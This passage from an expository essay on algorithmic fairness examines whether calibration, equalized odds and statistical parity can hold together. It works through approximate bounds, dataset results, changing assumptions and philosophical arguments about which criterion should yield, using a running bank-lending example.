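Miconi measures this by dividing the number of people predicted positive by the number who are positive, the ratio Thorndike wanted to equalize in 1971. This ratio is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. Stewart and colleagues also consider a ratio version of base-rate tracking, in which E(S) / p must be the same in every group. They state that it too is compatible with equalized odds only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, but the bank that lends to half of each group's repayers and to no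 defaulters is again an exception. It approves 30% of Group A, where the base rate is 60%, and 15% of Group B, where the base rate is 30%. The ratio is 0.5 in both groups, and the error rates are equal.

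## How much conflict remains when small gaps are allowed?

The conflicts so far concern classifiers that must meet each criterion exactly, but most auditors accept a small gap. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem for this case. Suppose a score satisfies calibration within groups and both balance conditions, with each equality off by at most ε. Then either the two base rates differ by at most f(ε), or prediction is nearly perfect, meaning that people with the outcome score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in each group. Here f is a continuous function that shrinks to zero as ε does.

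The theorem's statement gives no formula for f. If a bank's two groups of applicants have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and the bank would accept gaps of 0.05, the theorem tells it that a limit exists but not whether that limit rules out its current score. Two papers from 2026 give formulas.

### Parity and equal error rates

Matsui Smola and Smola bound the predictive signal, TPR − FPR, of any classifier that comes close to both statistical parity and equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group,

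|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ΔSP + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

where ΔSP is the gap in selection rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The bound follows from the formula that splits a selection-rate gap into an error-rate part and a base-rate part. If both gaps are zero, it gives back the exact conflict, in which TPR = FPR.

Suppose the bank allows each gap to be as large as 0.05. The right-hand side is then 0.10 / 0.30, so TPR and FPR can differ by at most 0.33 in either group, compared with 0.6 now. The bank could reach this limit by approving 50% of repayers and 16.7% of defaulters in Group A, and 55% and 21.7% in Group B. The selection rates would then be 0.367 and 0.317, and all three gaps would be exactly 0.05. But the bank would refuse about half of the people who would repay.

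A companion result counts the mistakes. If error rates match exactly across groups, the share of wrong decisions is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − ΔSP / |p_A − p_B|)

where p is the base rate of all applicants together, here 0.45. With a selection-rate gap of 0.05, this comes to 0.375, or 750 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants. The bank makes 400 today, and refusing everyone would make 900. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore recovers only a small part of what exact parity costs.

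With tolerances of 0.05, the bound has no effect when the base rates are within 0.10 of each other. If they differ by 0.05, for example, the right-hand side is 2, and TPR − FPR can never exceed 1. The exact theorem applies equally to base-rate gaps of 0.01 and 0.50, so it does not show that the conflict is trivial in the first case and severe in the second.

### Three datasets

Matsui Smola and Smola measured the conflict on three datasets. They compared men with women in Adult Income, which records whether people earn more than $50,000. They also compared Black and white defendants, using 5,278 people from COMPAS, and white and non-white respondents to a 2018 census survey of incomes in California. On each dataset, they looked for the rule with the largest signal among those with exactly equal error rates, allowing a separate, partly random threshold for each group.

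The rule's selection-rate gap must equal that signal multiplied by the base-rate gap. The last column shows the result of applying the bound with tolerances of 0.05.

| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Largest TPR − FPR with equal error rates | Resulting selection-rate gap | Most TPR − FPR can be if both gaps stay within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 | 0.76 |
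| Census income | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 | No limit |

Staying within the tolerance would require a developer to give up accuracy only on Adult Income. On the census data, the base rates are close enough for a good classifier to nearly meet both criteria. On COMPAS, the score predicts reoffending too weakly to separate the groups much, so a rule with equal error rates has a selection-rate gap of only 0.04.

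In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the best signal under equal error rates was the same as the best that any threshold rule achieved in the harder-to-predict group. Allowing unequal error rates added signal only in the other group.

These figures describe the data used to fit the rules. On new people, the gaps added up to 1.09 times the minimum for the rule's signal on Adult Income, 1.005 times on the census data and 1.87 times on COMPAS. The COMPAS test set had only about 800 people, too few to tell a rule at the minimum from one with more than twice the necessary gap. Matsui Smola and Smola also tried three methods that train a model's internal features to hide group membership. Every result respected the bound, as algebra guarantees, but most had gaps well above the minimum for their accuracy.

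### Calibrated scores with small gaps

Matsui Smola and Smola also give an explicit version of the approximate theorem for calibrated scores. As before, let x be the average score of a group's defaulters and y that of its repayers. If both groups' scores are calibrated, then

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − y_A + x_A) = p_B (y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B)

The bracket on the left measures how far Group A's scores are from perfect, since a perfect score has y = 1 and x = 0. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. In the lending example, both sides equal 0.183.

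If both balance gaps are at most 0.05, the bracket can be at most 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17, so repayers must score at least 0.83 higher than defaulters on average. The current difference is 0.39, and few lenders can predict repayment well enough to reach 0.83. A score that just meets the requirement would give repayers an average of 0.93 in Group A and 0.88 in Group B, and defaulters an average of 0.10 in Group A and 0.05 in Group B.

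Parity and calibration leave even less room for compromise. To bring the calibrated average scores of 0.6 and 0.3 closer together, the bank has to let them drift from the base rates by different amounts. This violates base-rate tracking, which requires equal drift in both groups. The gap in average scores plus the gap in drift must be at least the base-rate gap, however accurate the predictions are.

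The table assumes a tolerance of 0.05 on each criterion, except that calibration in the middle row is exact.

| Criteria | Base rates 0.30 apart | 0.20 apart | 0.10 apart | 0.05 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | TPR − FPR at most 0.33 | At most 0.50 | No limit | No limit |
| Calibration within groups and both balance conditions | Repayers outscore defaulters by at least 0.83 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.50 | No limit |
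| Equal average scores and base-rate tracking | Impossible | Impossible | Possible | Possible |

A classifier can therefore come close to both parity and equal error rates only if it doesn't separate repayers from defaulters too well, but it can come close to both calibration and balance only if it separates them well enough.

### An identity for the total

Elzayn and Goldin found an equation that adds up the gaps in calibration and in error rates. It needs a score that is calibrated overall, so that a fraction s of all the people with score s turn out positive, but not necessarily calibrated within each group. For two groups,

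weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × [P(A ∣ Y = 1) − P(A ∣ Y = 0)]

where P(A ∣ Y = 1) is Group A's share of the people with the outcome. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (S − Y)² over everyone. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates at a given score, and imbalance is the gap between their average scores at a given outcome. Each gap gets a weight equal to the share of people at that score or outcome, multiplied by Group A's share of them and by Group B's share. Gaps count most where there are many people and the two groups are evenly mixed. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

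The total comes from the association between group and outcome. In the lending example, repayers from Group A make up 30% of all applicants, compared with 22.5% if group and repayment were unrelated, a difference of 0.075. A score that predicted every person's outcome correctly would reproduce all of that association. An imperfect score reproduces part of it, and the rest has to appear as a gap between the groups among people with the same score or the same outcome.

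A yes-or-no decision fits the equation if everyone approved gets the overall PPV as a score and everyone refused gets the overall FOR. In the lending example, these are 720 / 940 = 0.766 and 180 / 1,060 = 0.170, and the mean squared error is 0.159. Group A accounts for 600 of the 900 repayers and 400 of the 1,100 defaulters, so the total is

0.159 × (0.667 − 0.364) = 0.048

The bank's error rates are equal, so all of this comes from the gaps in PPV and FOR. The PPV gap of 0.226 has a weight of 0.113 and contributes 0.0255. The FOR gap of 0.176 has a weight of 0.129 and contributes 0.0226.

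Other ways of handling the same 2,000 applicants give different totals and divide them differently.

| Score or decision | MSE | Total | On miscalibration (PPV and FOR gaps) | On imbalance (TPR and FPR gaps, or average scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-valued score itself | 0.137 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Decisions at a threshold of 6/7 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
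| A better classifier, with TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.05 in both groups | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 |

The four-valued score is calibrated within groups, so its total gap consists entirely of balance gaps. Turning the score into decisions discards information and increases the total. At the 6/7 threshold, the bank achieves predictive parity, but the total is even larger and comes mostly from gaps in error rates.

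For the same applicants, only better prediction reduces the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements here, but that holds only for the criteria in their equation. The equation does not include statistical parity, which the better classifier in the last row is further from satisfying.

We can also use the equation to work out how accurate a classifier must be to have small gaps. If the gaps in PPV, FOR, TPR and FPR are all at most 0.05, their weighted sum cannot exceed about 0.024 for these two groups, because the weights are limited too. The mean squared error must then be below 0.08, half its current value.

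### Gaps that cancel

The terms in the equation can be positive or negative, so a gap against one group can offset a gap against the other. Suppose instead that each group had 500 repayers among its 1,000 applicants. Group A would have the same share of all repayers as of all defaulters, so the total would be zero for any classifier. Now let the TPR and FPR be 0.8 and 0.2 in Group A but 0.6 and 0.4 in Group B. The bank makes 200 mistakes in Group A and 400 in Group B. The groups differ by 0.2 in each of TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR, but the positive and negative gaps cancel exactly in the equation.

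A small total is therefore not evidence that a classifier treats the groups alike. The weighted sum of the gaps' absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the total and may be far larger. Elzayn and Goldin say that the cancellation is arithmetic and that they do not claim it is ethically acceptable. A regulator who cares about the worst gap has to measure it directly.

Their experiments used COMPAS and three other public datasets, on income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model with more and more features. As the error fell, the total of the miscalibration and imbalance terms also fell, while the split between them shifted and some terms changed sign. The equation holds algebraically, so its agreement with the results mainly confirms that their estimates work on finite samples.

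The second experiment is more informative, because the behavior of existing fairness methods cannot be worked out by algebra alone. Elzayn and Goldin ran nine of them from two open-source libraries. Methods that reduced miscalibration tended to increase imbalance, and vice versa. They also tended to lose accuracy, which increased the total. Similarly, as the penalty on imbalance in a logistic regression on COMPAS grew, imbalance fell but miscalibration rose by more. When the penalty covered only defendants who reoffended, the imbalance among the others grew until it changed sign.

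### Earlier evidence from approximate criteria

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2022), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice than researchers assume. They listed combinations of FPR, FNR (1 − TPR) and PPV for two groups, in steps of 0.01, and counted those consistent with Chouldechova's identity. When each rate could differ between the groups by up to 0.05, they found many such combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 0.2. The number was highest when both base rates were near 0.5, and it increased with PPV.

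Much of this room exists because low error rates, like low selection rates, make absolute gaps look small. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and both groups have a PPV of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.5, the identity requires FPRs of 0.056 and 0.024. The first is more than twice the second, but the difference of 0.032 is within the tolerance. Elzayn and Goldin use their equation to explain why more accurate models do better in this count, since a smaller error leaves less unfairness to distribute.

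Bell and colleagues then used real data on school exams, loans, diabetes and American census surveys. They required each rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group, because allowing a difference of 0.05 would permit FPRs of 0.002 and 0.04, one 20 times the other. For lists of various lengths, in which about 30% of the people selected were false positives, they used an optimization program to look for a selection that met all three conditions without lowering PPV.

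At least one list length worked for 29 of 32 combinations of prediction task and protected attribute. Every list length worked for predicting high income, where the base rates for women and men differed by 0.11. In a task about travel time, where base rates differed by up to 0.21 between racial groups, lists of up to 55% of the people worked. In the three combinations where no list length worked, base rates differed by 0.06 to 0.18 and were below 0.3 in every group.

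The program chose people using their true outcomes, so it proved only that a suitable list exists. A model might not be able to find one from the information available beforehand. The conditions also leave out the false omission rate, which matters greatly for short lists. Suppose the bank has money for only 100 loans and chooses as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
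| Loans | 47 | 53 | 0.89 |
| Borrowers who repay | 35 | 35 | 1.00 |
| PPV | 0.745 | 0.660 | 1.13 |
| FPR | 0.030 | 0.026 | 1.17 |
| FNR | 0.942 | 0.883 | 1.07 |
| FOR | 0.593 | 0.280 | 2.12 |

The list meets all three of Bell and colleagues' conditions, although the base rates differ by 0.3. The FNRs are close because the bank rejects almost every repayer in both groups, but a repayer in Group B is twice as likely to get a loan as one in Group A (11.7% versus 5.8%).

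Near-parity and nearly equal error rates are easy to achieve together here. With so few loans, TPR − FPR is below 0.1 in both groups, and the bound by Matsui Smola and Smola then requires only small gaps. Elzayn and Goldin's equation gives a total of 0.074, more than for the bank's original decisions, and almost all of it comes from the FOR gap. Among the people the bank refuses, 59% of Group A would have repaid, compared with 28% of Group B.

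*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that aims for statistical parity, equalized odds and sufficiency together by adjusting the scores of an already trained model. The method sorts the scores into bins and calculates, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It moves people as little as possible while keeping the gap between groups in every bin within a set limit.

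With 50 bins and a limit of 0.03, the method found solutions on all eight prediction tasks tested. But 0.03 is a loose limit when each bin holds about 2% of the people. Suppose Group A had 3% of its members in each of the top 25 bins and 1% in each of the others, and Group B had the reverse. Each bin would have a gap of 0.02 and pass, but a lender who approved everyone in the top 25 bins would approve 75% of Group A and 25% of Group B.

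On new data in the travel-time task, the largest gap in any bin, averaged over 20 trials, fell from 0.031 to 0.021 for parity, from 0.040 to 0.027 for equalized odds and from 0.174 to 0.148 for sufficiency. The model ranked people almost exactly as well as before. The remaining sufficiency gap makes the combination of criteria possible, because under exact parity the base-rate gap is a weighted average of the sufficiency gaps in the bins. A largest sufficiency gap of 0.148 therefore allows any base-rate gap up to that size.

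Hsu and colleagues give a different reason why there is no contradiction. They argue that their definitions avoid the strict trade-off by counting the people in each bin, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compare sums of scores. That difference matters for calibration but not for the conflict between parity and sufficiency, so the method could not find a solution for groups with different base rates if every limit were zero.

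## Do the conflicts disappear when the assumptions change?

The impossibility theorems rest on four assumptions: the outcome is either yes or no, the base rates are fixed, the records of the outcome are correct, and a single score or decision has to meet every criterion. In practice, one of these assumptions often does not hold.

### Outcomes with more than two values

Borrowers often repay part of a loan. Let Y be the share that an applicant would repay, from 0 to 1. Calibration within groups then means that people with score s repay an average share of s in each group. Balance means that people who would repay the same share have the same average score in every group.

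Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect score meets both conditions even though the groups' average outcomes differ. In lending terms, suppose Y is the share of a loan that a person would repay, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally common. The score is 0.25 for anyone who would repay up to half the loan and 0.75 for anyone who would repay more. Group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half Y has the same distribution in both groups.

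People in the upper half repay 0.75 on average whatever their group, so the score is calibrated. Two people with the same Y always have the same score, so it is also balanced. Group A repays an average share of 0.70 and Group B only 0.30. The score is still far from perfect, since it gives 0.75 both to someone who would repay 51% and to someone who would repay everything. Its errors cancel out within each half because the mix of groups is constant there.

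The example depends on a sharp boundary, since nobody who would repay less than half can get the higher score. If every outcome could occur with every score, and calibration and balance applied to whole distributions and not only to averages, the groups could not differ in their distributions of scores or outcomes. Among people with a given score and outcome, calibration would make Group A's share depend only on the score, and balance would make it depend only on the outcome. The share would therefore be the same for every combination of score and outcome.

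The conflict also returns if the bank reduces the outcome to yes or no. Suppose it calls a loan good when the borrower repays at least 60%, and each group has 1,000 applicants. In Group A, 180 of the 280 people who repay less than that (64%) have the higher score. In Group B, only 20 of the 920 people who repay less than that (2%) have it.

For scores that are calibrated overall, Elzayn and Goldin prove that two conditions restore the impossibility. Group A's share of the people at each outcome must move in only one direction as the outcome rises, and the average score must never change by more than the outcome does. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because the score jumps by 0.5 as Y crosses one half. Whether a real model meets the second condition depends on how its developer builds it, including how strongly training pulls predictions towards the average.

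Richer outcomes can also create new conflicts. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, study the assignment of homeless households to several kinds of service. One possible criterion requires that households in each group gain the same amount, on average, over their worst option. Another requires that they fall equally short of their best option, on average. Both can hold only if the average difference between best and worst is the same in each group.

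### Base rates that respond to the rule

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem has an exception for equal base rates, and an institution can sometimes create them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose their outcome knowing how a classifier will treat them. Imagine a tax office that exempts some people from audits on the basis of a score. Complying with the tax rules has a private cost c, which differs between people, and an exemption is worth r. A person who complies gets the exemption with probability TPR, and a person who does not gets it with probability FPR. Complying therefore pays if

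c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose cost is below this limit. With the lending example's rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the limit for an exemption worth $1,000 is $600.

In Penn and Patty's method, the institution equalizes error rates across groups by making some decisions at random, then adjusts r for each group until every group complies at the same rate. Predictive parity, sufficiency and statistical parity then hold as well.

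The table restates their three examples, with normally distributed costs in thousands of dollars and TPR − FPR = 0.6. People with negative costs would comply without any incentive.

| Costs in Group A | Costs in Group B | Comply without incentives (A, B) | Value of the exemption (A, B) | Comply with incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 50%, 16% | 0, 1.67 | 50% in both |
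| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 50%, 16% | 3.33 in both | 84% in both |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 50%, 84% | −3.33 in both | 16% in both |

In the first row, Group B's costs are higher throughout, so the same incentive always produces less compliance there. To equalize compliance, the exemption has to be worth more to Group B. If it were worth $1,670 to Group A, for example, it would have to be worth $3,330 to Group B. In the second row, costs vary more in Group A, and one large incentive brings both groups to the same level of compliance. In the third, a common incentive can equalize the groups only by penalizing compliance, which lowers it in both.

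The drawback of the first solution is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. But those depend on a person's income, while this scheme sets the stakes by the protected attribute itself, which is much harder to defend. The institution would also have to find out how costs differ between groups, although it cannot observe those costs.

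The model fits only behaviour that people can still change, such as paying taxes or following regulations. It does not apply to a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. Loan repayment is in between, since some borrowers default because they lose their jobs, and no incentive would have helped them.

### Arrests as a record of crime

The equations that link error rates, PPVs and base rates hold for any outcome Y an auditor chooses. They constrain a score's results as a predictor of rearrest and as a predictor of reoffending, but the base rate of reoffending is different and nobody has measured it. Part of a gap between groups in recorded rearrest rates may therefore come from policing.

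One might expect the gaps in error rates to shrink if the true base rates were equal. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, tested this on COMPAS. They supposed that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which raises the white base rate to the recorded Black rate of 0.51. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody was arrested wrongly and that the records of Black defendants were complete. The result depends on what scores the hidden reoffenders had. Their formulas, applied to ProPublica's counts, give these rates:

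| | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| White, if all hidden reoffenders scored below 5 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| White, if hidden reoffenders scored like recorded ones | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| White, if all hidden reoffenders scored 5 or more | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

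Although the base rates are now equal, neither error rate for white defendants can match the rate for Black defendants in any of these cases. If hidden reoffenders scored like recorded ones, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 0.21 to 0.29. Northpointe's defence would fail too, because 77% of high-scoring white defendants would be reoffenders, compared with 63% of high-scoring Black defendants. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria, but a score built on skewed records may still violate them.

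How much the racial gap in arrests misstates the gap in offending probably depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested.

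Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, compared Black defendants in the COMPAS data with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics, and estimated a gap in risk of 12% to 19%. They treat the gap as racial bias and argue that a fairness constraint can make a model worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. That argument is sound wherever arrests are a poor record of crime. The estimate is harder to interpret, because the comparison cannot separate biased policing from real differences missing from the data.

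### Outcomes recorded only for some people

In the consumer lending data that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyses, the lender funded 44.9% of applications, so the outcomes of the rest are missing. A lender can fill them in with predictions, but errors in those predictions distort the audit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the measured TPR equals the true TPR times the ratio of real positives to recorded positives. Suppose the bank correctly predicts 120 repayers among the people it refused in Group A, but also predicts 120 in Group B when there are really 60. Group B then appears to have 360 repayers instead of 300, and its measured TPR is 0.8 × 300 / 360 = 0.67. The auditor would report a ΔEO of 0.13 for a classifier whose true ΔEO is zero.

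In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimated the missing outcomes for 595,186 cases in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Outcomes are missing for detained defendants because only released defendants can miss a court date or be arrested again. The city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so if one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge does, but some release 85% or more, and Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the more lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

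*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) reports misconduct rates among released defendants of 27% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. Its estimates for all defendants are 34.6% and 43.6%. Correcting the records therefore widened the gap in base rates from about 7 percentage points to 9.

The correction also changed the measured disparity in an algorithm's recommendations. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 points more often for white defendants. An audit of released defendants alone would have understated this gap by 1.2 points, which Arnold and colleagues consider a small bias. Their method corrects only for missing outcomes and still counts new arrests as misconduct, so any bias in policing remains in the corrected figures.

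### A calibrated score and a separate decision

The theorems allow a calibrated score to produce decisions with equal error rates, as the bank's four-valued score does at a threshold of 0.5. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* when a developer can build such a score deliberately. If the lender uses one cutoff for everyone, a suitable score exists if some decision rule with equal error rates has, in each group, a positive predictive value at or above the cutoff and a false omission rate below it.

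The condition is easy to meet at 0.5 but hard at 6/7. At 6/7, at least six loans in Group B must be repaid for each default. Group B has 300 repayers and 700 defaulters, so the TPR must be at least 14 times the FPR. Equal error rates then require the same ratio in Group A. But even the safest applicants in Group A, those who score 0.9, include 72% of the group's repayers and 12% of its defaulters, a ratio of only 6. With these data, the bank could satisfy both criteria only by lending to nobody. Better data would help by raising the ratio the bank can reach.

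When a solution exists, Reich and Vijaykumar start from the most accurate score and find the equal error rates that cost the lender least. They then rebuild each group's scores separately, randomly moving some people to a different score while keeping the group calibrated. On COMPAS, with a cutoff of 0.54, this removed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants.

They also simulated a lender with survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. They equalized only the true positive rates of people with more and less education, which went from 0.795 and 0.661 to 0.727 for both groups. The lender's loss, which counts refusing a good borrower as 1 and lending to a bad one as 10, rose from 0.517 to 0.532 per person. The loss was the same when they equalized the rates without requiring calibration. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative,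 raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the true positive rates to 0.603 and 0.518.

This only reconciles calibration of the score with equal error rates of the decision. The decisions still have unequal PPVs or FORs, the scores still fail at least one balance condition, and statistical parity still fails. A second lender with a different cutoff could get unequal error rates from the same scores. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep error rates equal for a range of cutoffs, but fewer datasets then allow a solution.

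The cutoff is the same for every group, but the scores still depend on group membership because the method rebuilds them by group. Two applicants with identical records can also receive different scores by chance. Because the rebuilt scores are less accurate than the originals, a lender with both would have a financial reason to use the originals.

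## Which criterion should give way?

When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of statistical parity, equalized odds and sufficiency. Some writers conclude that every such score is unfair in some respect. Others conclude that fairness does not require all of these criteria, but disagree about which to drop.

### A fair predictor that fails ten criteria

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration by elimination. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. To find such a predictor, Hedden imagines people who are each randomly given a weighted coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores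 the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Suppose each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
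| FOR | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds in this example. The other ten fail even though the two rooms have equal base rates, so the impossibility theorems don't explain the failures. The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50.

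Hedden does not claim that rooms resemble races or sexes, which have histories of oppression and affect how people live. But one fair case is enough to refute a claim that fairness always requires a given criterion. A gap in error rates can still be evidence of unfairness, for example if it comes from a proxy for group membership.

Passing this test is not in itself a reason to require calibration. Hedden's reason is that without calibration, the same score would correspond to different probabilities in different groups, so people who relied on the score would in effect treat individuals differently because of their group. Hedden notes that this argument may support only sufficiency, because whether a score matches the actual frequency is a matter of accuracy.

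Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A held a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B held one with a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated within both rooms. Hedden would rather give up the rule than calibration.

### People are not coins

We can measure a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a model has to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that this difference matters morally, because a prediction from other people's records conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual. Such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair, and equalized odds could be one of them. Hedden's case cannot rule this out, because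 each score in it comes from the person's own coin.

Hedden also describes a version in which ordinary people, with ordinary features, go to the two rooms at random. But this version assumes that each score equals the person's true probability, and estimates based on other people's records cannot guarantee that. This leaves open whether real predictors must satisfy equalized odds.

Hu (2024) raises a different objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

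| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black, aged 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 35 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All | 0.925 | 0.675 |

Among people with a score of 8, the share who have the outcome is 0.8 for Black people, for white people, for 35-year-olds and for 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 0.8 if we go by her race, 0.675 by her sex, and 0.7 by her race, sex and age together.

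Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group to use. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group for her. An imperfect predictor cannot be calibrated within every group, because one could always form a group out of the people it got wrong. The problem does not arise in the coin case because the label contains everything relevant about the coin.

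Defenders of calibration can reply that they only meant to compare groups. Hu answers that an average over one of Emily's groups is little comfort to Emily. Calibrating a score within many overlapping groups reduces the problem but does not solve it. Hu does not conclude that calibration is worthless, and argues that other group criteria have the same problem when they are used to defend claims of fairness to individuals. The objection therefore weakens the case for giving calibration special status, but it is not an argument for equal error rates.

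Other philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing calibration with a weaker condition, Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and unlike calibration, it can hold together with equalized odds in realistic cases. Someone who accepts Spanning as a substitute need not choose between the two families of criteria, but has to explain why the part of calibration that Spanning drops does not matter.

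### Error rates and the people far from the threshold

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration concerns belief, while fairness usually concerns action. Calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score. Error rates bear on what the judge should do, because they show how often people who would not reoffend get a high score.

Hellman recommends comparing groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which shows how a tool balances the two kinds of mistake. Hellman does not say that fairness requires equal error rates. If the ratio differs between groups, the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. The ratio is 1 in both groups of the lending example. In the coin case it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, but an investigation would find nothing wrong. This fits Hellman's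 view that unequal ratios are a reason for suspicion and not unfair in themselves.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. If a score is calibrated and n(s) people in a group have score s, the group's false positive rate at threshold t is

FPR = Σ n(s)(1 − s) for s ≥ t, divided by Σ n(s)(1 − s) for all s

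A lender can use the same t for everyone, but n(s) will still differ between groups.

At a threshold of 0.5, the bank in the lending example approves 140 of Group B's 700 defaulters, an FPR of 0.20, the same as in Group A. Suppose 300 more people from Group B apply, all with a score of 0. The bank refuses them, as it refuses everyone with that score, and its other decisions stay the same. Group B now has 1,000 defaulters, so its FPR falls to 0.14 and the bank no longer satisfies equalized odds, although it has not treated any applicant differently. To restore equalized odds, the bank would have to approve 60 more defaulters in Group B or 24 fewer in Group A.

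Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal standards would show up among borderline applicants, but an error rate also depends on people far from the threshold, like the 300 new applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone.

They also warn that equalizing error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. When the bank requires a score above 6/7, the TPR is 0.72 in Group A and 0.12 in Group B. To raise Group B's TPR to 0.72, the bank would have to lend to 300 people in that group who each have a 0.6 chance of repaying, and 120 of them would default.

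The most accurate estimate may have to use the protected attribute. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that this is why Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate tools for men and women. Hellman supports the same remedy. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a model that includes race can use housing only for white defendants.

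The weak point in the argument for one threshold is that the distribution of risk depends on what the lender knows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that changing the features used for prediction can reverse which of two people has the higher predicted value. If a bank has poor data on Group B, many people in the group will get middling scores, and some reliable borrowers will miss the threshold. The bank could then blame the resulting error rates on the group's distribution of risk when its own lack of data caused them.

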